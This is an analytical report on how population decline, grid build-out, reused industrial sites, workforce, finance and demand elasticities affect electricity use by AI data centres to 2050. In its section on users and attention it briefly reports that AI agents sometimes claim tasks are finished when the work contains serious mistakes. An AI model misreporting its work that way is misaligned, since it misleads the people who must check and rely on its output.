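New data centres will probably use 49 TWh in 2035 and add 6.6 GW to peak demand. Households and small users will use about 17 TWh less over the decade to 2035, partly because of efficiency. That reduction is about a third of what the data centres need. Without the new data centres and chip factories, total consumption would fall to about 789 TWh.

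Japan's planners were slow to foresee rising electricity demand. In 2022 they expected consumption to fall to 823 TWh by fiscal 2031, according to Argus Media's *Japan’s Power Demand Forecast to Fall Towards 2031-32* (2022). They now forecast 833 TWh for that year, only 1% more. More importantly, they now expect growth instead of decline, because consumption has since fallen further than they expected and must rise to reach that level. A utility that expects demand to decline has little reason to order a new plant, even if its forecast is nearly right about the level.

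The change has already led to new orders. Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 27* (2026) reports that eight large utilities will build or expand substations at 30 locations, adding about 15 GW of capacity by the early 2030s. That is more than twice the peak demand planners expect from new data centres by 2035. The government also wants to replace 11 to 14 nuclear reactors by the 2050s, according to a separate Shulman Advisory summary (2026).

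Replacing old grid equipment can be very slow. TEPCO Power Grid started replacing a 21 km high-voltage line to Shinjuku, in central Tokyo, in 2019, and one of its three circuits is due in 2030 and another in 2035. Old power plants also need replacing. Zawya's *Japan could face potential power supply crunch in 2050* reports that Japan would be 89 GW short in 2050 if demand reached 1,250 TWh, the top of the planners' range, and nobody replaced ageing plants. Both assumptions are extreme, but the estimate shows that a country can't rely on its existing plants indefinitely.

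### China's expansion with a shrinking population

China adds far more generating capacity than any other country, even though its population is falling. To meet the demand growth that the IEA forecasts to 2030, China needs an extra 59 GW of average output every year, while the United States needs less than 10 GW. If China's new plants had an average capacity factor of 25%, which is plausible for a mix of wind and solar, it would have to build nearly 240 GW of capacity a year.

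A country can build power plants quickly even while its population falls, as China has. Its builders have stayed busy because factories keep expanding and cars, heating and industry have switched to electricity. Electricity's share of the energy Chinese consumers use has doubled since 2005, to over 27%.

China's industrial growth has not yet ended. Its electricity demand is growing by a smaller percentage each year, but by more terawatt-hours than over the past decade, so builders' orders have probably not begun to shrink. When they do, China will have enormous factories for panels, batteries and grid equipment, and few old power plants to replace. AI developers elsewhere could benefit from this spare capacity if trade barriers such as the American solar tariffs came down.

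### Closed smelters, mills and power stations

Developers have already begun to take over the sites and grid connections of closed factories, especially aluminium smelters.

| Site | Former use | Closed | Plan for data centres | What developers can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Aluminium smelter | 2022 | 482 MW, under construction | Land and power lines |
| Rockdale, Texas | Aluminium smelter | 2008 to 2017, in stages | Up to 200 MW for computing | Grid connection and water rights |
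| Eastalco, Maryland | Aluminium smelter | 2010 | Large campus on land sold in 2021 | 2,100 acres, cleaned up and levelled |
| Ohgishima, Japan | Steelworks | 2023 | 60 MW from fiscal 2031, more later | Land and a 190 MW power plant |

Hawesville is the best-documented conversion. Its owner, the bitcoin-mining company TeraWulf, described it in an energy plan for the Kentucky government (TeraWulf 2026). TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and site, and Anthropic, which has signed a 20-year lease on the data centre, will install about $10 billion of computing equipment. The existing power lines will serve the data centre, and TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades.

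The site has a grid connection but no electricity supply. The local utility will buy the data centre's electricity on the regional market rather than generate it at its own power plants. The smelter's closure in 2022 freed electricity, but other customers may have taken that up since, or power plants may have closed. For the regional grid, the data centre is 482 MW of new demand. The developer still gains a great deal by not having to wait for a new power line.

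The Ohgishima project also reuses a power plant. The steelmaker JFE has a 190 MW plant there, about 20 km from central Tokyo, and JFE and Mitsubishi Corporation plan to build data centres next to it (Mitsubishi Corporation, 2026). The steelworks shut down in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Steelmaker JFE and Mitsubishi sign MOU to develop data centers outside Kawasaki*, and the first data centre would open about eight years later. That is no faster than a slow grid connection, although a developer starting today would wait only five years.

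The other American examples also took a long time. Bell, in *From smelters to servers*, notes that workers began shutting down the Rockdale smelter in 2008 and that its owner, Alcoa, sold the site only in 2021. Owners may wait years hoping to restart a smelter, and then they have to clean up the land. Hawesville went from closure to construction in about four years, probably because data centres had made such sites valuable by then.

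Power stations are another source. TeraWulf has also bought the Morgantown power station in Maryland. The two sites together have about 1.5 GW of potential capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026), so Morgantown would account for about 1 GW. In Japan, the power company JERA plans a data centre using up to 400 MW inside its Chiba power station, and a subsidiary of Tokyo Gas plans a data centre at a former paper mill in Kushiro.

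### How much power these sites could supply

A smelter's former load can be estimated from its output. At 15.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, the middle of Bell's range for two American smelters, the calculation is:

average load = tonnes a year × 15.5 ÷ 8,760

| Closed US smelter | Yearly capacity | Former load |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Tennessee | 291,000 tonnes | 515 MW |
| Intalco, Washington | 279,000 tonnes | 494 MW |
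| Massena East, New York (last two production lines) | 84,000 tonnes | 149 MW |

Alcoa wants to sell ten closed or partly closed American sites to the data-centre industry, as Reuters reported in *Alcoa seeks to sell 10 sites to data centres*. If each had a 500 MW connection, together they would provide 5 GW. The real total must be lower, because the list includes a site for storing refinery waste, a small chemical plant and Massena East. Data centres also face competition from other buyers. In April 2026 Alcoa was close to selling Massena East to NYDIG, a bitcoin miner, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

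Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that American data centres will need about 95 GW of additional connections between 2025 and 2030. Alcoa's ten sites could supply at most about 5% of that. Power stations could add more, since 20 sites like Morgantown would provide 20 GW. But a line that carried power away from a station can't always bring the same amount back, because the plants and lines at the other end may not be able to supply it.

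Industrial demand for electricity may also recover. Century Aluminum, which sold the Hawesville site, plans a new smelter in Oklahoma with a capacity of 750,000 tonnes a year, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling. Even at 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, the smelter would draw about 1.2 GW, two and a half times as much as the Hawesville data centre.

### Workers

A shortage of workers would be harder to fix than a shortage of sites. The AI boom may already be leaving the United States short of electricians, and a long lull in growth makes such shortages worse because companies that aren't growing hire few apprentices.

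Suppose a country has 100,000 power-line workers and electricians with careers of 40 years. If their ages are evenly spread, 2,500 retire each year. Expanding the workforce by 30% in five years then takes 8,500 recruits a year. If a hiring lull has left half of the workers within ten years of retirement, 5,000 retire each year and the same expansion takes 11,000 recruits a year. An apprenticeship typically lasts several years, so many of the recruits would qualify only towards the end of the five years.

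Low birth rates reduce the number of possible recruits even before the population peaks. Everyone who will turn 18 before late 2044 has already been born. Flowers and colleagues expect shrinking workforces to hold back economic growth and encourage companies to automate.

On the other hand, a country with a stable or falling population needs fewer new houses, schools and roads, and many of the people who would have built them have skills that power companies need. Developers can also afford to pay them well. The Hawesville project, worth about $14 billion, needs 800 to 1,000 construction workers. Paying 1,000 workers an extra $100,000 a year for three years would cost $300 million, or about 2% of the project's value. High wages can quickly draw electricians away from other work, but training more of them takes years, so a shortage of workers mainly causes delays.

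### Money and interest rates

A stagnant economy has less income to invest than a growing one, but it also needs less investment. If a country's buildings and machines are worth three times its yearly output and the economy grows by 3% a year, it must invest 9% of output to keep that ratio constant, on top of replacing what wears out. If growth stops, it no longer needs to invest that 9%. AI capital spending in 2026 is about 1% of world output, so the end of growth could in principle free up far more money than AI now uses.

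Whether that money would be available depends partly on how ageing affects saving, and economists disagree about this. Many argue that ageing lowers interest rates, because people who expect long retirements save more and companies with fewer workers need less equipment. Others expect rates to rise once large generations retire and spend their savings, and governments borrow to pay for pensions and health care. Both effects are real, and their balance may change as these generations move from saving to spending. Because of this risk, Flowers and colleagues urge governments to build clean grids while finance is available, before populations age much further after 2060.

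Higher interest rates would affect long-lived equipment most. The table shows the yearly payment on a $1 billion loan repaid in equal instalments over the equipment's life.

| Equipment | Years | At 4% | At 7% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | $225 million | $244 million | 9% |
| Gas plant | 25 | $64 million | $86 million | 34% |
| Power line or nuclear plant | 40 | $51 million | $75 million | 48% |

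For an AI developer, though, the chips would account for most of the extra cost. A gas plant for a 1 GW data centre costs about $5 billion, so the higher interest rate would add $110 million a year. On Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for computing hardware, it would add about $490 million a year. Higher interest rates would therefore slow AI mainly by making computing more expensive. They could also worsen the power shortage indirectly, because utilities that borrow for decades would build fewer power lines and plants.

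### Whether AI can rebuild the industry

The best reply to these worries is that AI investment is itself an industrial expansion. Data centres need turbines, transformers, cables and construction crews, so their demand can replace the orders that housing and heavy industry no longer provide. Engine makers are already expanding their factories, and Japanese utilities are building substations again. North America's grid reliability monitor expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, according to Osmonbekov. Its forecast of that growth rose by 69% in one year.

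However, AI is a riskier customer than the ones it would replace. In a growing country, other users eventually need any surplus power supply that utilities build. In the United States, demand outside data centres should grow by about 5 GW a year until 2030. At that rate, if an AI bust left 20 GW of unwanted supply, other users would absorb it in about four years. In a stagnant economy, they would never absorb it, so a lender would have to rely on AI developers for the whole life of a plant.

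Data centre developers can take on much of that risk by contract. At Hawesville, TeraWulf has agreed to a 15-year term and must post security equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill. It also pays any increase in the market price of electricity, and the local utility can cut off the data centre before ordinary customers in an emergency. The utility therefore risks little of its own money. But 15 years is shorter than the life of most power plants, and someone building a plant for AI in a stagnant economy would probably want a longer commitment or a higher price.

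## Whether demand for computing depends on the number of people

A smaller population would need less computing if people were no richer than today, but it could need more if the world's total income stayed the same. Over the next decade or two, both effects will probably be small compared with the growth in computing per person.

People affect demand for computing in four roles. They use AI and have limited time for it, they pay for it, they do work that AI might take over, and they do the research that makes AI better and cheaper. To see how each role matters, suppose the world had half as many people. Total income would halve if income per person stayed the same, or it could stay the same if each person became twice as rich.

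| Role | Half the people, same income per person | Half the people, same total income |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Demand halves | Demand roughly halves, unless AI agents need little supervision |
| Payers | Demand halves | Demand rises if spending on AI grows faster than income |
| Workers | There is half as much work to automate | Demand rises if AI replaces the missing workers |
| Researchers | AI improves more slowly | Each researcher uses more computing |

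Even a halving of demand would set AI back by only one year if its electricity use were doubling annually, or about three years if it were growing by 25% a year.

### Users and their attention

People who read every answer can use only as much AI as they have time to read. If all 8.2 billion people sent 100 chatbot requests a day, at 0.3 watt-hours each, they would use about 10 GW on average, little more than half of what AI-focused data centres already use. Half as many people would use half as much, and doubling their incomes would not give them more hours to read. Advertising and recommendation systems, which also use a lot of AI computing, depend on people looking at screens too.

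Use per person is still growing. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026). Six months after opening an account, people use its products about 50% more each day than in their first month and try twice as many kinds of task.

AI agents make human attention less of a limit on demand for computing, because a person can start a long job in a minute and do something else while it runs. If everyone in the world started 100 agent jobs a day, at 50 watt-hours each, the jobs would draw about 1,700 GW on average, half of the world's present electricity use.

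The best evidence on heavy agent use comes from AI developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day. An earlier OpenAI report put the median at just over $600 in mid-August, so median use roughly quadrupled in about two months. A population shrinking by 0.5% a year would take nearly 280 years to fall to a quarter of its size, the decline needed to offset a fourfold rise in use per person.

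The electricity behind $2,400 of AI can be estimated roughly:

1. SemiAnalysis puts the revenue of companies that sell their own models' answers at up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or $11.40 per kilowatt-hour.
2. At that rate, $2,400 of AI takes about 210 kWh. It would take more if revenue per gigawatt were lower.
3. Using 210 kWh a day is an average draw of about 9 kW, over six times the average American's share of the country's electricity use.
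4. Two million people using AI at this rate would draw about 18 GW.

One person in 4,000 could therefore use as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025. OpenAI's researchers are unusual, because their employer supplies the AI at less than list price and few other jobs would justify spending $2,400 a day on it. But their use shows that a small number of people can create very large demand for computing.

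Researchers' attention still limits their use of agents to some extent. Each researcher runs agents for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At busy times, two-thirds of them run four or more agents at once. However, someone has to check the work, because agents sometimes report that it is finished when it contains serious mistakes, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes. If checking one job takes 20 minutes, a person can supervise 24 jobs in an eight-hour day. If more reliable agents cut that to two minutes, half as many people could supervise five times as many jobs in total.

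### Payers and their income

Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by one percent. If it is constant and prices don't change, then:

demand = constant × people × (income per person)^elasticity

Halving the population halves demand for computing if income per person stays the same. If total income stays the same, income per person doubles, and the change in demand depends on the income elasticity of demand for computing.

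| Income elasticity | Demand with half the people and the same total income |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of the original |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.6 | 152% |
| 2.5 | 283% |
| 3.5 | 566% |

At an income elasticity of one, people spend a fixed share of their income on computing, so only total income matters. Above one, a small rich population buys more computing than a large poor one with the same total income. But very high elasticities can't last. AI capital spending is now about 1% of world output. At an elasticity of 2.5, that share would grow 2.8-fold each time income per person doubled, reaching about 23% after three doublings.

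Training fits this formula less well than inference, because a developer trains a model once however many people use it. With half as many customers, the developer would still have to do the whole training run, but would earn about half as much revenue if those customers were no richer. It would then have to charge each customer more or train a smaller model.

In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested how much income and price matter. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a computer model of energy, land use and the economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand, and ran it for the United States to 2050. Their baseline holds energy per operation fixed and assumes that use rises 2.5% for each 1% rise in income and falls 0.7% for each 1% rise in price (elasticities of 2.5 and −0.7). AI data centres then use about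 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity.

Varying the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Kim and colleagues conclude that income growth could drive AI's electricity use in the long run and that price-based policies alone would do little to limit it.

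The result for price is probably weak evidence about how people respond to prices. With energy per operation fixed, the price of computing in the model should change little, so the elasticity makes little difference. But if the price fell tenfold, use would rise by a factor of 1.6 with an elasticity of −0.2 and by a factor of 16 with an elasticity of −1.2.

The strong effect of income is largely an assumption. Nobody has measured the income elasticity of AI computing, so the researchers borrowed values from other service industries, which range from 1.6 to 2.0. The baseline of 2.5 is above that range, and the 150% increase comes from an even higher value. For prices, they relied on studies of internet services and Bitcoin. They acknowledge that the model simplifies AI computing and that other countries may respond differently.

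AI computing also grows very slowly in the model. In the baseline, it only doubles between 2030 and 2050, whereas the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. In another scenario, efficiency improves by about 34% a year until 2035, close to the recent rate for AI chips. Kim and colleagues dismiss the resulting electricity use as implausibly low, but AI electricity use rose by 50% in 2025 despite efficiency gains of this size. World output grew by only about 3% that year, so rising income can explain very little of the present boom. Most of it must come from better AI, lower prices, new users and investors' expectations.

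Income could matter more once most people and companies have adopted AI. The effect of a smaller population on demand for computing would then depend mainly on whether people were richer.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing can increase total use because it makes more jobs worth doing. Suppose a company has 10 million invoices, and an AI check saves an average of 20 cents per invoice. At 50 cents a check, the company would check only the few invoices where a mistake would be expensive. At 10 cents, it would check them all. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* (2026) argues that more capable AI has the same effect, since a business can then fix problems that once took too much of a specialist's time.

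Economists call this the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough that better efficiency raises total energy use, they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox.

Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity. In the table below, the price and the energy per operation both fall tenfold, and the elasticity appears without its minus sign.

| Price elasticity | Basis | Growth in computing | Electricity use |
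|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cloud computing, recent estimate | 3.2-fold | 32% of the original |
| 0.63–0.94 | Cloud computing, recent estimates for several types of service | 4.3- to 8.7-fold | 43–87% |
| 1.2 | Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 16-fold | 158% |
| 1.42 | Simulation of AI use | 26-fold | 263% |

The three cloud estimates come from a review of earlier research in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), which found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of AI computing. The more recent cloud studies suggest that greater efficiency would save electricity, but they measured demand for rented servers, which may respond differently from demand for AI.

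The figure of 1.42 comes from a simulation of a 50% price cut in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), so it reflects assumptions about customers and is not a measurement. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) also predicts an elasticity above one for AI inference, because lower prices open up new uses.

When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, a million tokens of input cost $60, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). By early 2026, a comparable or better model cost 10 cents, a 600-fold fall in under six years. Total spending on AI still rose. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes this as consistent with a rebound, but spending may also have risen because the models improved and millions of people heard of them for the first time.

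A rough calculation shows the same difficulty. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so they must have done the equivalent of at least 15 times as much work. If prices also fell tenfold and nothing else changed, the elasticity would be about 1.2. But a lot else did change, so the true elasticity could easily be below one.

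The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, points out that the share of US output paid to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even though the number of computers soared. Their prices fell faster than their number grew relative to the economy. People could likewise eventually use far more AI while spending a smaller share of their income on it.

Population affects how many more tasks would be worth doing by computer if the price fell. Half as many people with the same incomes would buy roughly half as many things, so companies would have half as many invoices to check. But that halving would happen only once, while the table shows that a tenfold fall in price would raise computing at least threefold.

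### Workers whom AI might replace

A smaller population reduces both the amount of work to do and the number of workers. In the thought experiment with the same income per person, both fall by half, so the economy needs half as much automation. With the same total income, half as many workers have to produce the same output, so machines have to do much more.

Ageing can raise the demand for automation even before a population shrinks. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries' use of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points went with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries.

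| Country | Robots per thousand industrial workers, 2014 |
|---|---|
| United States | 8.4 |
| Japan | 13.8 |
| Germany | 17.1 |
| South Korea | 19.7 |

If the United States had had Germany's demographic trends, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been about half as large. Automation might conceivably have caused some of the ageing, for example by discouraging young immigrants. To check, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates and found much the same effect on robot adoption.

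Their evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI. They found no effect of ageing on the use of computers, and the effect on robots came from the mix of ages, not from the population's size or slower growth. In their explanation, companies buy robots because younger and middle-aged people, who do most of the manual factory work, become scarce as a population ages. Older workers more often do service and support jobs, many of which language models could do. An ageing country might therefore have plenty of office workers but too few welders, which would encourage it to buy robots before chatbots. Factory robots use electricity mainly in the factory, though developers would need data centres to train more capable ones.

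Still, a country whose whole workforce is shrinking will eventually run short of office workers too, which would give companies a reason to invest in AI. But Flowers and colleagues warn that fewer workers with less to spend would eventually hold back consumer demand, especially if the owners of machines took most of the gains.

If the world has 3.5 billion workers and their number falls by 0.5% a year, it loses 17.5 million workers annually. If one present-day AI chip, drawing 1.7 kW including overheads, could replace each of them, the replacements would add about 30 GW of electricity demand every year. That is well above the roughly 17 GW that the same rate of population decline would free each year.

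However, such a decline is unlikely before the 2050s, and chips should be far more efficient by then. A tenfold improvement would cut the extra power to 3 GW a year. One chip per worker is also a guess. The median OpenAI researcher's agents already use at least as much electricity as five such chips, and they haven't replaced the researcher. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That suggests people who use agents constantly already see them as a substitute for some colleagues.

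### Researchers and ideas

Fewer people may also produce fewer ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people have been looking for them. In a simple version of his model:

growth rate of ideas = constant × people^λ ÷ ideas^β

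Here λ measures how much additional people help produce new ideas, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the population keeps shrinking, the flow of new ideas falls toward zero and income per person levels off while the population continues to fall. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

Suppose productivity is growing by 1% a year when population starts to fall by 1% a year. With values of λ and β estimated from past research, income per person eventually levels off at 60% to 90% above its starting point. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at 170% above its starting point.

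This model gives an outcome between the two versions of the thought experiment. After a century of 1% annual decline, with λ = 1, the population would be 37% of its original size. Income per person would be 43% higher, so total income would be about 52% of the original. If prices and technology stayed the same, demand for computing would be 65% of the original at an income elasticity of 1.6, and 89% at 2.5. The population declines half as fast in the UN's low variant, so the effect on demand for computing would be modest for a very long time.

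Fewer researchers could also mean slower progress in chips. If efficiency improved by 30% a year instead of 40%, after ten years each operation would take about twice as much electricity as it would have at 40%. But computing would be more expensive, so people would use less of it. If the price of an operation is proportional to the electricity it uses, the two effects cancel out at a price elasticity of demand of one. At a higher elasticity, slower progress would reduce AI's total electricity use.

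A smaller world population could still have as many chip designers, because they are a tiny share of all workers and companies can attract more by paying them well. A shortage of researchers would also make AI more useful in research. Jones acknowledges that AI could keep living standards growing while the population falls, and in his 2025 talk he considered a future with billions of virtual research assistants. The number of these assistants would depend on chips and electricity, so computing would partly replace people as the source of new ideas.

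Research with AI already uses more computing per person. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, and computing could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Whether AI can make output independent of population depends on which tasks still need people. Suppose a research project takes a researcher ten days, and AI can do nine days of that work almost instantly. The researcher can then finish at most ten times as many projects, however many chips the company buys. Half as many researchers would finish half as many projects and use about half as much computing. If AI could also do the tenth day's work, the number of projects would depend only on chips and electricity.

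Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold up everything else "weak links", and thinks AI has to automate the vast majority of them before economic growth speeds up much. Jones and Tonetti (2026) modelled three possibilities:

- **AI automates every task.** Income grows without limit in about two centuries, and workers' share of it falls to zero.
- **Some tasks always need people.** Growth slows in the long run, and nearly all income goes to workers.
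- **The tasks that need people keep shrinking but never disappear.** Owners of capital keep receiving about a third of income.

Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in all three because of the weak links. Output would stop depending on population only if AI automated every task. Demand for computing could then keep growing while the population fell. If some tasks always needed people, a smaller population would eventually mean less output and less computing.

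People are still essential to AI research. The researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said people came up with all of its central ideas, according to Infobae. Some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out of conversations with the company's coding agent, and one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

### Five pathways to 2050

The main long-range study of data-centre demand, *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), includes little direct discussion of population. It projects electricity demand under five scenarios that climate researchers use to describe how population, income and technology might develop.

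1. They compared two periods. From 2010 to 2017, efficiency gains kept data centres' electricity use almost flat. From 2020 to 2024, demand for digital services grew faster than efficiency.
2. For each period, they estimated how data centres' electricity use changed when a region's score on the UN's index of digital government rose by 1%. The index covers telecommunications, education and online services. Electricity use fell by 0.5% in the earlier period and rose by 7.5% in the later one.
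3. They started from the IEA's 2025 projections for 2030 and applied these rates to forecasts of how digitally developed each region would become. The earlier period gave the lower bound and the later one the upper bound.
4. They set their central estimate to be consistent with the IEA's projection for 2035.

For example, if a region's score rose by 4% over five years, its electricity use would fall by 2% at the lower rate or rise by 34% at the upper rate, before an adjustment for regional differences.

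The world's data centres would use between 1,800 and 5,000 TWh in 2050 across the five pathways, an average power of 205 to 570 GW. The lowest figure comes from "Regional Rivalry", a divided world of nationalism and slow growth, and the highest from "Fossil-fuelled Development", which has rapid economic growth. In the middle pathway, the central estimate is 2,500 TWh, about 5% of the world's expected electricity use, with bounds of 770 and 4,300 TWh. The uncertainty about efficiency and demand for services within this pathway is therefore larger than the difference between the pathways.

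This was especially true in North America and Europe. In Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, differences in social and economic development mattered more, because data-centre markets there are younger and depend more on rising incomes and new infrastructure. Part of this contrast may come from the index, which has a maximum score of 1. Rich countries already score highly, so their scores can't differ much between pathways.

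Fan and colleagues describe the method as a rough guide for building scenarios, because they had too few years of data for a proper statistical model. It assumes that the relationship between digital development and electricity use found in two short periods will hold for decades. If AI agents change that relationship, 5,000 TWh could be too low.

Population affects the projections only indirectly. It is one of several inputs to the forecasts of digital development, along with income per person and research spending, and it determines each country's weight in the regional averages. In the standard versions of these pathways, Fossil-fuelled Development has one of the smallest populations in 2050. Regional Rivalry has the largest and uses the least electricity for data centres, but it is also the poorest and its economy grows the slowest. Isolating the effect of population would require running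 the same pathway with different populations, first holding income per person fixed and then holding total income fixed.
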